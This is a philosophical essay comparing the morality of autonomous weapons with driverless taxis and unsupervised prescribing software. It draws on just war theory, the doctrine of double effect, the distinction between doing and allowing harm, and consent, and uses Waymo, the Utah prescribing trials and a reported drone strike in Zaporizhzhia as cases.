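# How lethal targeting differs morally from automated driving and medicine

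## Three kinds of machine decision and the charge of a double standard

Software now makes decisions in driving, medicine and military targeting that used to require a trained person, and a wrong decision in any of these fields can kill. The ethics of handing such decisions to machines is a young branch of applied philosophy. It borrows heavily from just war theory, the much older study of when a state may go to war and how its soldiers may fight. Writers on the subject often compare the three fields because an argument about one is usually extended to the others. The case for letting machines drive is soon used to support letting them fight, and worries about "killer robots" are soon applied to self-driving taxis.

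Saying that a machine "decides" is shorthand for saying that a program's output, rather than a person, determines what happens in a particular case. People still write the program, set its limits and choose to switch it on. How much they leave to the program varies widely between systems.

### A taxi, a prescribing app and a drone

A driverless car, as meant here, is one whose software does all the driving, with nobody at the wheel to take over. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis of this kind. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported in September that the service had reached 14 cities. California's regulator counted 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state that month, or about 51,000 a day, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The rider names a destination, and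 the software uses the car's sensor data to estimate what nearby cars and people will do next and sets the steering and speed accordingly. Some of these decisions distribute risk between people, such as how much room to leave a cyclist or how hard to brake when another car follows close behind.

A Waymo car can injure its passengers, but also people in other cars, cyclists and pedestrians. According to Hubbard, Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger, so anyone the car hits on those miles did not order a ride. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports that US federal agencies have been investigating how the cars behave around school buses, where a child crossing the road is not a customer either.

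Most medical software advises a clinician, who then decides. Here, a medical system counts as deciding only when it diagnoses or prescribes and no clinician makes a decision about the individual patient before treatment. Nolla Health, a New York company, has begun a trial in Utah that is meant to work this way. The patient scans their face with a phone and fills in a medical history. The software scores the acne from clear to severe, uses the score and the history to pick one of eight creams or gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how physician review decreases in stages. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out. The software sends the next 400 patients' prescriptions without prior review, and a physician checks them weekly. After that, a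 physician spot-checks at least a tenth of the prescriptions once a month.

The machine is due to take over the decision from the 101st patient, though the trial started on 5 October 2026 and may not have got that far. A 2024 Utah statute makes the trial possible by letting regulators agree not to enforce certain rules against a particular company while it tests a product, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The person at risk is the patient. Nolla's chief executive, who has an interest in the matter, says the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

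Another Utah trial, in which a chatbot called Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor once wrote, has higher stakes. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes the original plan, which covered 190 common drugs. Doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, and the software would then act alone. In July 2026 doctors were still reviewing every order, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), and members of the state's medical licensing board had asked Utah to stop, citing side effects and drug interactions. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) found doctors still approving each renewal in October. It reports that the software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of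 those recommendations. These figures come from a limited set of cases and from doctors who take part in the programme, so they are weak evidence of how the software would do alone. For now Doctronic only proposes renewals for a doctor to approve, so Nolla's later stages are the better example of a machine that decides.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human action. In an example from *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (Leveringhaus, 2022), an army programs such a weapon to search for and destroy enemy tanks. The weapon will attack only enemy tanks, but nobody can easily predict which tank it will select, or where and when it will attack.

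Many weapons that newspapers call autonomous do less than this. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* describes the more common Ukrainian practice, "target lock", in which a person picks the target and marks it for the drone's camera, and the drone then holds its course even if jamming cuts the link to the operator. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* relays an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, that such guidance raises hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. But a person still selects the target, and the same CSIS study concluded that no system in Ukraine yet found, selected and engaged targets entirely by itself.

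A strike on 6 July 2026 appears to have changed that. A Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, explains how Ukrainian experts think the drone worked. An operator programs it to fly to a particular place, here the petrol station, where onboard software picks the final target by matching the camera image to kinds of object it has learned to recognise, such as propane tanks. This drone failed to steer around a nearby building and never reached the tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The article also quotes Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing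 civilian deaths.

The evidence for autonomy is circumstantial but fairly good. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the half-dozen in the group was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside drones of this type, holding images of the terrain and code that showed which kinds of object the software had learned to attack. However, all of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who belong to one side of the war, and the wreckage that the *Times* photographed came from drones other than the one that killed the three people. Other coverage, such as *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), relies on the same investigation and so adds no independent support.

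A weapon like this can harm its targets and anyone near them or near the place where it goes wrong, while its operators are usually far away. In this respect it is more like the empty taxi than the prescribing app, whose mistakes harm the person using it.

### What the rules of war permit

Just war theory distinguishes whether a war is just from whether soldiers are fighting it justly. Nearly all the debate about autonomous weapons concerns the conduct of the fighting. The standard modern account, Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), which Leveringhaus follows, starts by dividing people into combatants and civilians. The other side may lawfully attack combatants, who are typically soldiers, but no side may target civilians. Some cases are unclear, such as a farmer who lays mines at night.

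The rule of distinction requires an attacker to aim only at combatants and military objects, but an attack can comply with it and still kill civilians. The rule of proportionality covers those deaths. It requires that the harm to civilians an attacker expects not be excessive in relation to the military advantage expected. Because both are forecasts, an attack that turns out badly may have been proportionate, and a reckless one that happened to hurt nobody may have been disproportionate. Bombing a munitions factory can be lawful even if people live next to it, but bombing their houses to frighten the government into surrender is unlawful even if fewer people die.

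These rules require different abilities of a machine. For distinction, a camera and a classifier may well be able to tell a tank from a bus, but Leveringhaus doubts that a machine can currently tell whether a person is a combatant. Proportionality requires an estimate of military advantage, which no sensor detects. The Zaporizhzhia strike is a slightly awkward example of either difficulty. If the petrol station served no military purpose, a person breached distinction by sending a weapon there at all. The software then chose among the things at the station, but the drone hit something else.

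Philosophers also use a notion of liability that the law does not use in this form. A person is liable to a particular harm when, through their own conduct, they have lost their right against it, so that inflicting it does not wrong them. A robber who points a gun at a shopkeeper is liable to the blow that disarms him but not to a beating the following week. Liability depends on what someone has done, whereas being a combatant is a matter of status, so a person can be a combatant without being liable to be killed, or the reverse. A conscript who defends his country against an unjust invasion is a combatant, yet he has arguably done nothing to forfeit his right to life. Some theorists want to replace Walzer's division for this sort of reason. Pedestrians and patients have hardly ever done anything that would make them liable to be killed, so the ethics of driving and medicine can usually do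 without the idea.

### The puzzle

In 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called machines that can take lives without human involvement "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant", and said that international law should prohibit them. Tens of thousands of people signed up to ride in Waymo's cars in Denver, San Diego and Tampa before the service opened there in 2026. Many people are drawn to both attitudes. Yet a driverless car can also kill someone because of a choice made by its software, not by a human, and some philosophers, Áron Dombrovszki among them, call it a double standard to fear autonomous weapons and welcome driverless cars. They make a parity argument, claiming that an objection to autonomous weapons applies equally to self-driving cars or medical machines, so one must accept them all or reject them all. Leveringhaus, though no enthusiast for these weapons, gives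 the charge some support. He warns that talk of repugnance may rest on a "Yuck factor", and that disgust is a poor guide to ethics.

Moral parity between automated cars and autonomous weapons doesn't settle whether to accept both or reject both. Someone who is sure that the cars are acceptable will conclude that the weapons are too, but someone equally sure that the weapons are an outrage can use the same reasoning to reject the cars.

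Advocates in all three fields also argue that machines can do less harm than humans. For automated driving and medicine, the claim is that the machine is safer than a person. One of Doctronic's founders told *Politico*, as Becker's Hospital Review reports, that his software is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The main ethical case for autonomous weapons, as Leveringhaus summarizes it, is that they would follow the rules of war more strictly than soldiers do and so reduce suffering and deaths.

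The objection that "nobody is responsible" comes from the debate about weapons. Autonomous machines sometimes do things that no programmer could foresee. If one of them kills wrongly, the argument goes, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the manufacturer, and pointless to blame the machine. Philosophers say there is a responsibility gap when a machine does wrongful harm for which no person can fairly be blamed. Only the last step of the argument mentions war, so it is easy to repeat about a taxi that runs someone over. In Utah's trials, people are already trying to prevent such gaps. Every Nolla prescription carries a clinician's name although no person writes it, and Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance that holds the software to a physician's standard of accountability.

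### What a relevant difference has to do

An argument transfers from one domain to another when its premises are true in both. To block the transfer, a critic has to find a difference that makes one of the argument's necessary premises false, and even a striking contrast may not do that.

The two Utah trials illustrate when a difference between cases is relevant to an argument. Suppose someone argues that software must not prescribe by itself, because a wrong prescription can do grave damage and only a doctor is likely to catch the mistake. The premise about grave damage is true for a long-term medicine with dangerous interactions. It is close to false for an acne cream, as Nolla's chief executive says in the product's defence, so that difference is relevant. Nolla's app also uses a phone camera where Doctronic's chatbot asks questions, but that difference doesn't affect the argument. Both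 trials are in medicine, so a relevant difference need not fall on the border between two domains.

Often an argument against autonomous weapons can be applied to cars or medicine only if one of its premises is rewritten. The responsibility argument, as Leveringhaus reports it, relies on the claim that killing in war is permissible only if someone can be held responsible for the use of force. That premise does not apply to driverless taxis, because a taxi company does not claim permission to kill anyone. A critic of driverless cars would need a different premise, perhaps that nobody may expose others to a risk of death unless someone will answer for the result. That may be true, but whatever made the original premise convincing for soldiers does not automatically support the new one.

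Some arguments offer only a pro tanto reason, one that always counts but that other reasons can outweigh. Such a reason may carry over to a new domain while the verdict does not, because the opposing reasons there are stronger. Showing that an argument fails to transfer also leaves its conclusion open. If "safer than a human" does not justify autonomous weapons, they may still be justified on other grounds.

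Critics of the parity argument mostly appeal to four differences. A weapon is meant to harm, whereas a car or a prescription harms only when something goes wrong. The person a weapon attacks, unlike a passenger or a patient, has not consented to the risk and gains nothing from the machine's use. An autonomous weapon also faces an opponent who is trying to deceive its sensors, which other drivers and patients are not supposed to do.

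## Harm that is aimed at and harm that is a side effect

The moral importance of the fact that a weapon is meant to harm and a car is not depends on whether harm is worse when someone intends it than when they only foresee it. The best-known answer is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm they foresee but do not intend, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm intentionally. A harm is intended if it is either the aim of the act or the means to that aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a man may kill an attacker in self-defence provided that he aims only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs.

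### Two bombers

Philosophers usually explain the doctrine of double effect with two pilots, one who violates the rule of distinction and one who complies with it. The terror bomber sets out to kill civilians in a city so that their government will surrender. The tactical bomber attacks a munitions factory, knowing that the people next door will die. Even if both raids kill the same number of people and do equally much to end the war, many people think that the tactical raid may be permissible and that the terror raid is not. The doctrine's explanation is that the terror bomber's plan works only if the civilians die, while the tactical bomber would be glad if the houses were empty.

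In 1949 Joseph Mangan, a Catholic writer, set out four conditions for permissibly doing something that has both a good and a bad effect. The act must not be wrong in itself, the agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and there must be a serious enough reason for allowing the bad effect. Catholic writers have traditionally treated the ban on intentionally killing innocent people as absolute. A secular defender can hold the weaker view that an intended harm needs a stronger justification than the same harm as a side effect.

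People who appeal to the doctrine of double effect sometimes forget its fourth condition, that the good achieved must be important enough to justify the harm. A doctor who treated kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine could truthfully say that he only meant to stop the pain, but he would still have done something terrible. Walzer adds that soldiers who expect to kill civilians as a side effect must accept some extra risk themselves, or give up some advantage, to reduce those deaths. The customary law of war also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions and, where circumstances permit, to warn civilians. So a tactical bomber may act wrongly even if he never aims at a civilian, and so may a taxi company that saves money on brakes, even if it doesn't intend the deaths that result.

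Both of these pilots kill civilians. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan, 1994) states the doctrine as a presumption against intended harm to the innocent. On that reading, the doctrine does not yet settle how to judge one soldier shooting another.

### Using people and removing them

Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended a version of double effect that concerns how an agent involves other people in his plans. In what he called direct agency, people are harmed at least partly because the agent deliberately involves them in something, and he does so because their involvement furthers his purpose. The terror bomber does this to the people of the city. In harmful indirect agency, the agent either intends no such role for the victims or intends one that is not what harms them. The tactical bomber's victims, for example, have no part in his plan.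 Quinn thought direct agency harder to justify because it expresses an offensive presumption that the victim is "available for one's purposes".

Quinn then divided direct agency into two kinds. In opportunistic agency, the agent benefits from the victim's presence and so uses the victim. In eliminative agency, the agent harms the victim to remove an obstacle or threat that the victim poses. He held that opportunistic agency is harder to justify.

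Shooting an enemy soldier is normally a way of removing him. If a sentry guards a bridge that a platoon needs to cross, the platoon has no use for him and would be glad if he had gone home. There are exceptions, such as a sniper who wounds a soldier to lure his comrades into the open, using him as bait. But an army that sends out an autonomous weapon to destroy tanks wants the tanks gone, as the platoon wants the sentry gone.

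Removing someone is still direct agency, because the platoon shoots the sentry on purpose, but a fact about the sentry may excuse it. McMahan uses "nullifier" for a fact that cancels the usual objection to intended harm. He thinks the most obvious nullifier is that the victim is not morally innocent, as when someone kills a culpable attacker. A soldier who takes part in an unjust invasion may fit that description, but a conscript who resists the invasion probably does not.

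All of this applies equally to a soldier with a rifle. The intention to harm can explain why an army must justify its drones differently from how a taxi company justifies its cars, but it cannot by itself explain what is wrong with letting a machine make the decision.

### A test for intention

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention in terms of an agent's choices. Roughly, an agent who acts intends an outcome if he would not have done the act had it made no difference to that outcome. The definition assumes that the agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products.

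Their example is a man called Louis, who plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance, so his death is worth 100 units to Louis, while Sibella's is worth nothing to him. Louis would not plant the bomb if it could not affect whether Rufus died, but he would plant it even if it could not affect Sibella. So he intends to kill Rufus and merely foresees that he may kill her.

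The precise test for whether an agent aims at an outcome is whether some other act would serve him at least as well if that outcome were going to happen anyway. When the outcome is harm to a person, a rougher test is easier to apply. The harm is a side effect if the plan would still be worth carrying out without the person there.

In the sentry example, suppose crossing the bridge is worth 10 to the platoon and firing subtracts 1, because it uses ammunition and gives away the platoon's position. Shooting him and crossing is then worth 9, which is better than staying put at 0. If there were no sentry, firing would bring no gain, so it would be worth -1. The precise version gives the same result, because if the sentry were going to be out of action anyway, the platoon could cross without firing and get 10 instead of 9. The platoon therefore intends to put him out of action.

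A commander who launches an autonomous weapon may not know whether it will find a target. Suppose it has an even chance of finding and hitting a tank, that hitting a tank is worth 10, and that a launch costs 1. The expected value of the launch is 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If there were no tanks in the area, it would be −1. The launch is worthwhile only because it might hit a tank, so the commander intends to hit a tank, though not any particular one.

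Suppose that a taxi ride is worth 1, that the chance of killing a pedestrian on the way is one in a hundred million, and that the taxi company counts such a death as a loss of a million. The expected loss from a collision is then 0.01, so the ride is worth 0.99. The company doesn't intend to hit anyone, and without pedestrians the ride would still serve its purpose and be worth slightly more, at 1.

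The same calculation shows Quinn's distinction between using people and removing them, if it covers the agent's whole undertaking and not just the harmful act. Without the sentry, the platoon gets 10 for crossing instead of 9. If surrender is worth 10 to the terror bomber and the raid subtracts 1, he gets 9 when there are civilians in the city. Without them he has no reason to fly and gets 0. So the terror bomber benefits from his victims' presence, whereas the platoon and the taxi company would be better off without theirs. The sentry and the pedestrian are both unwelcome, but the platoon deals with the sentry by shooting him, while the taxi's software is there to steer around people.

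Harm done by an automated car can also count as aimed at. Suppose a taxi's brakes have failed and it is heading for a concrete barrier. If it goes straight on, its passengers lose 10. If it steers into a small car alongside, the small car will crumple and cushion the impact, so the passengers lose only 2 and the people in the small car lose 5. A program that minimises the total loss will steer, because 7 is less than 10. Without the small car, the taxi would hit the barrier a little further along and its passengers would still lose 10, so there would be no reason to steer. By this test, the plan uses the small car, and it also uses the people inside if the car and its occupants count as a single thing that the taxi hits. In Quinn's terms this is opportunistic, which makes it harder to justify than shooting the sentry, other things being equal.

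### Whose intention counts

It is doubtful whether a taxi's software can intend anything. Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, discusses an argument by Talbot, Jenkins and Purves that it cannot, because acting intentionally requires beliefs or desires, these require consciousness, and machines are not conscious. Christian List, by contrast, thinks a machine could have beliefs and desires in the sense that a company can, although neither is conscious.

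The doctrine of double effect can apply to machines even if we don't know whether machines have intentions, because people plan how to use them. The test requires only a person with goals and options. It is hard to apply because several people are involved and their goals may differ.

In most cases, the intention that matters for double effect is that of whoever decides to use force in a certain place for a certain purpose. An arms manufacturer might gladly build a weapon that is never fired, since it could profit by selling it as a deterrent. The soldier who launches the weapon may care only about obeying orders, and might launch it just as willingly if he knew it would hit nothing. But the commander's plan depends on the hits, and the soldier knowingly carries it out, so it would be odd to say that nobody intends the harm.

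Designers matter more when they decide what the weapon will attack. In the Zaporizhzhia strike, if Ukrainian experts are right, the operator chose only the petrol station. Whoever put propane tanks on the software's list of objects decided part of the plan of attack. If they chose the tanks because the explosion would kill bystanders, the software carried out an intention to kill that the operator might not have known about.

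Mistaken attacks are harder to classify. Suppose an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a tank and destroys it. McMahan points out that one can intend an effect under one description and not under another, as when a pilot means to bomb some civilians but does not know that his cousins are among them. The commander intended to hit whatever the software identified as a tank, but not to hit a bus, and his plan would have gone better without one. In this respect the passengers' deaths are closer to a pedestrian's death under a taxi than to the sentry's. Fear of "killer robots" is often fear of such mistakes, which are not intended killings of civilians. The lack of intent does not make them acceptable, just as it does not excuse the company with the bad brakes.

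### Crash software and targeting software

Engineers can plan for an accident that a human driver would have only a split second to react to. Stanford CIS's *You or the pedestrian* quotes Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, who wrote in 2014 that software for choosing the best crash "seems an awful lot like a targeting algorithm". He feared that manufacturers would have their cars hit vehicles with good safety records, such as Volvos, or motorcycles whose riders wear helmets, because the people in or on them are more likely to survive.

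A Fortune article (2016) describes a similar dilemma, on which Lin commented. A truck is close behind, so the car has to swerve instead of braking. It can hit a sport-utility vehicle on the left, which could probably take the impact, or a sedan on the right, which might not. According to the article, a car that always chose the sturdier vehicle would be targeting a class of vehicle "through no fault of its own".

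In both lethal targeting and automated driving, software classifies objects from sensor data and ranks them, and somebody may die because of the ranking. But suppose a car's software assigns a penalty of 3 to swerving left into a sport-utility vehicle and 6 to hitting a sedan. Swerving left would carry no penalty if the sport-utility vehicle were not there. The car goes left in spite of that vehicle, so neither the engineers nor the owner intends to hit it. The same is true if the car swerves into a motorcyclist wearing a helmet. A commander, by contrast, launches a weapon in order to hit the target, so the launch is wasted if the target disappears.

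This does not answer Lin's other worry, that it seems unfair to direct a danger at people because they bought a safe car or put on a helmet, and that doing so might discourage these precautions. But that objection is about how the software distributes harm, and it would be just as serious without any comparison to weapons. The case of the small car used as a cushion is different because the plan does depend on the car being there. Lin's comparison with targeting seems to me, if anything, too mild for that case. An engineer could forbid such manoeuvres and keep the rest of crash optimisation by not letting the software count a protective effect of hitting someone as a benefit.

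The Stanford Encyclopedia reports another of Lin's examples, in which an automated car rounds a corner on a cliff road and meets a school bus in its lane. The car could drive over the edge to spare the children, killing its own passenger. The passenger's death would be a side effect, since an empty car could go over the cliff and spare the children without killing anyone. Whether the passenger agreed to ride in a car programmed this way is a separate question, and may well be the more important one.

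### Doing harm by driving on

Someone can foresee a harm and allow it rather than do it. Most people think killing someone is worse than letting them die, even if the motives are the same, and this distinction can conflict with the one between intended and foreseen harm. Woollard illustrates this with Bob, who has been bitten by a snake and will die unless he gets to hospital. In one case, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can only get past by pushing it down a slope, where it will crush a man called Victor. In another, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it with his car but would then reach the hospital too late. Bob doesn't intend Victor's death in either case, yet it seems wrong for him to push the boulder and permissible for him to drive on.

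Woollard's explanation is that our bodies and possessions would not really be ours if others could interfere with them whenever this was useful, or if we always had to put them at others' service. Bob interferes with something that belongs to Victor when he pushes the boulder, whereas a moral requirement to block the rolling boulder would force Bob to put something of his own at Victor's service.

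It is less clear how to judge harm done by a machine. Woollard's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* describes a driverless car taking an injured passenger to hospital along a narrow road where a pedestrian is trapped. The car cannot swerve, so it must either stop, in which case the passenger will die, or drive on and kill the pedestrian. Woollard thinks the car should have to stop, and that the best explanation is that driving on would be doing harm rather than allowing it. Yet the passenger is only sitting in the car, and the software may not be an agent. Rain and lightning harm people without violating a right not to be harmed, and Talbot and colleagues place autonomous machines closer to natural disasters than to human agents.

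Quinn imagined a rescuer on a train heading to save five people who will otherwise die. A man is on the track, and the rescuer could stop the train but lets it run on because he wants to reach the five. Quinn thought that the rescuer does harm through the train, rather than merely allowing it, since he controls the train and wants it to go on. Woollard is not fully persuaded by this reasoning. Someone who sees a log rolling towards his enemy and does nothing, hoping that it will hit, allows harm despite his control and his intention. A frightened driver who fails to swerve doesn't intend harm but still does it, because we treat a car as an extension of the person who drives it.

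We do not yet have a habit of treating a driverless car's movements as anyone's doing, and Woollard thinks there may be no correct answer about whose doing they are. We may need a convention, but we should not pretend that the movements are nobody's doing and that a pedestrian therefore has no claim against being run over.

This means that the distinction between doing and allowing harm does not separate weapons from automated taxis. Launching an armed drone is plainly doing harm, and a commander who could call it back but lets it fly on is in much the same position as Quinn's rescuer. If Woollard is right, the taxi does harm too. An unintended harm can therefore be hard to justify, and a taxi company cannot answer the pedestrian's family just by saying that it never aimed at anyone.

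### Weapons without victims and harm without wrong

Some autonomous weapons do not target people. Suppose a system shoots down incoming missiles, and the debris sometimes injures people on the streets below. The defenders would fire just as readily if the streets were empty, so the injuries are side effects, as they are when a taxi crashes. Any injuries caused by a drone that attacks empty vehicles are also side effects. This is one reason some people want to ban only weapons that target people.

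A commander who attacks a crewed tank might well fire even if the crew had climbed out, because he wants the tank destroyed before someone else can drive it. On a strict application of the test, he intends to destroy the tank and only foresees the deaths. Yet few people would accept that a soldier killed inside his tank is a bystander to the attack.

Civilians who die in a lawful attack are bystanders, and their deaths are side effects whether or not a person approved the strike. A single launch can therefore combine an intended harm with a foreseen one. Somebody must justify the intended harm by pointing to facts about the target, and the foreseen harm by weighing it against the benefits of the attack. This resembles weighing road deaths against the benefits of driving, but it is usually much harder, because a taxi company deals with a tiny probability of death on each of many trips, while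 an attacker may be almost certain that particular people will die.

Medicine sometimes involves intended harm too. A surgeon who amputates a gangrenous leg intends its loss as a means, since there would be no reason to operate if the leg stayed on. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses amputation to show that someone can cause harm as a means and still have a perfectly decent attitude towards the harm and the patient. McMahan lists consent among the nullifiers, and here the patient also gains far more than he loses. An objection to autonomous weapons based merely on their aiming at harm would also apply to a surgical robot that amputated without supervision. To exempt the robot, the objector has to add that the patient agreed or that the operation was for his own good.

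A doctor who gives morphine to a dying patient does not intend the death if she would give the drug even if it did not shorten the patient's life. This has long been a popular example of double effect, but it is not a very good one, since palliative specialists agree that properly used opioids rarely hasten death. In assisted dying, however, a doctor supplies a lethal drug at the patient's request and would have no reason to supply it if it did not kill. She intends the death as plainly as the terror bomber intends the deaths in the city. But the doctrine is about harms, so it does not apply if the patient and the doctor both regard an earlier death as a benefit. Opponents of assisted dying deny that death is a benefit or that a patient's permission is enough, and double effect cannot settle that dispute.

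### Does intention really matter?

The tank crew case raises what philosophers call the problem of closeness. Delaney's *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* describes the worry that what looks like an intended bad effect often turns out to be an intended neutral effect closely connected to a foreseen bad one. Jonathan Bennett argued that even the terror bomber need not intend any deaths. He needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends, so his plan would still work if they then came back to life. Philippa Foot imagined explorers with dynamite who are trapped in a flooding cave because a fat man is stuck in its mouth. She thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they meant only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him.

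Even under a formal definition, whether someone intends a harm can depend on how one describes the case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track. The side track loops back to the main one, and only the body of a man on the loop will stop the trolley. If the model treats hitting the man and his dying as separate variables, whoever pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If it treats them as one variable, she intends his death. They accept that intention depends on the model, and they suggest that the single variable is right for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. An army could therefore choose variables that make the deaths it causes count as unintended. First Things' *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect* warns against a much older version of this, in which a person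 makes any act lawful by telling himself that he means to be doing something else.

Quinn tried to avoid the problem by dropping the requirement that the harm itself be intended. On his view, it is enough that the terror bomber deliberately involves the civilians in an explosion. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, reply with two cases about a bomb in a library. In the first, we send Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to carry it away from some valuable books, and it kills her. In the second, we carry it away ourselves and leave it on the table where she is working. We involve Mary in our plan only in the first case, so Quinn must say that it is harder to justify. The two cases seem equally bad to Fischer and colleagues, and I think most readers will agree. Some defenders of double effect would answer that the doctrine need not explain everything wrong with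 leaving a bomb beside Mary, because other principles can condemn it.

McMahan's repair seems more promising for machines. On his account, an agent also falls under the stricter standard if he intends some effect on a person and believes that this effect will be enough, in the circumstances, to cause serious harm or make it very likely. The terror bomber intends his bombs to hit civilians and knows that this will seriously harm them. An attacker who means to blow up an occupied tank knows that the explosion will seriously harm the crew, so the stricter standard applies to him even if he insists that he was aiming at the vehicle. It would not apply if the tank were empty. The taxi that uses a small car as a cushion falls under the stricter standard in the same way. Ordinary driving does not, because the plan does not include any effect on a pedestrian.

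There is also some evidence that people's moral views shape their judgments about intention, rather than the reverse. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. If so, a critic may describe the deaths that weapons cause as intended because she already objects to the weapons. Calculating numbers like those for the sentry and the taxi before deciding what is permissible offers some protection against this bias, but the bias can still affect the choice of variables.

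T. M. Scanlon and Judith Jarvis Thomson raise a more basic doubt, denying that an agent's intention bears on whether an act is permissible. Suppose that a pilot asks whether he may bomb a munitions depot next to a school. Thomson thought it would be strange to tell him to examine whether he would be doing it to destroy the depot or to kill the children. He needs to know what the raid will destroy and whom it will kill. *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'* uses a similar pair of raids, identical in outward behaviour. For Scanlon, a bad intention shows that the agent reasoned badly, but it doesn't make an otherwise permissible act impermissible.

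McMahan's examples support the opposite view. A man sends his rich uncle out in the rain to close the car windows, and by a one-in-a-million chance lightning kills him. In a second version, the man does the same thing because he hopes lightning will kill his uncle and he will inherit. McMahan thinks this difference in intention transforms the morality of the act. Scanlon could reply that it transforms only our opinion of the nephew. I don't think the example decides the matter, because the risk is so small that it is hard to say what the uncle could complain of in either version.

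Another response keeps the doctrine of double effect but changes which intentions count. Frugé (2019), in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, takes up the complaint that the standard version makes permissibility depend absurdly on the agent's actual intention, and looks to possible intentions instead. A similar approach suits machines rather well, because when software chooses the targets, there is no pilot whose state of mind could matter. People can examine the plan before launch, since part of it is written down as a list of targets and a set of weights. They can ask whether it would still make sense if the people it will harm were somewhere else.

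Even if Scanlon is right, much of the contrast between the cars and the weapons remains in another form. On his view, the terror raid is impermissible because the principles that permit killing in war permit it only for the sake of destroying military targets, and the raid has none. A taxi company can defend its service without claiming that any collision does some good, but an army that shoots the sentry must explain what shooting him will achieve and why he is someone it may shoot for that purpose.

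## Who has consented to the risk

Consent can excuse exposing someone to a harm that nobody intends, just as it helps to justify the intended harm of an amputation. A parachuting club may drop people out of a plane because they agreed to it. Consent only partly distinguishes patients and passengers from the targets of weapons. Cars and medical software also endanger people who never agreed to the risk, and some philosophers think that soldiers have agreed to be shot at.

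### The parts of consent

Consent is a person's informed and voluntary permission. The person must know roughly what will happen and what could go wrong, have the capacity to understand and weigh this, decide without threats or overwhelming pressure, and then agree, in words or by a sign that both sides understand. On capacity, Justia Verdict's *Is Informed Consent Necessary When Artificial Intelligence is Used for Patient Care* (2024) quotes a 1914 opinion by the judge Benjamin Cardozo, who gave the right to decide about one's own body to people "of adult years and sound mind".

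Permission extends only to what the person agreed to. A patient who lets a dentist fill a tooth has not agreed to have it pulled, and she can change her mind while he is preparing the drill. He also needs her actual consent, even if the treatment is good for her or she would have agreed if asked. A man who borrows his neighbour's ladder while she is on holiday may be right that she would have lent it to him, which is a decent excuse, but he still took it without her permission. Philosophers call the agreement a person would have given "hypothetical consent", and arguments about soldiers often rely on it.

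### Patients

Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a doctor who recommends surgery to a patient with prostate cancer. She explains the operation and its risks at length but doesn't mention that software recommended surgery over monitoring the tumour, based on his age, the tumour's size and other details in his records. Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, concludes that she has probably not breached the American law of informed consent. Some states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would, and others what a reasonable patient would find important. Under either test, courts do not expect doctors to list everything that shaped their advice, such as half-remembered lectures and their last thirty patients, and software seems to be another such influence. Doctors already recommend aspirin without explaining how it works, and Cohen thinks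 they mainly need good evidence that the software improves decisions, even if nobody can explain how it reached its answer.

The best argument on the other side compares the software to a substitute surgeon. In a New Jersey case, a patient agreed to let one surgeon operate but another did, and the court treated this as a failure of consent. Cohen finds the comparison stronger the more automatically a doctor adopts the software's recommendation. In the later stages of the Nolla trial, no doctor is meant to look at a prescription before it goes out, so the comparison is about as strong there as it can be. But someone who scans her face with a phone to get acne cream presumably knows that she is not seeing a doctor.

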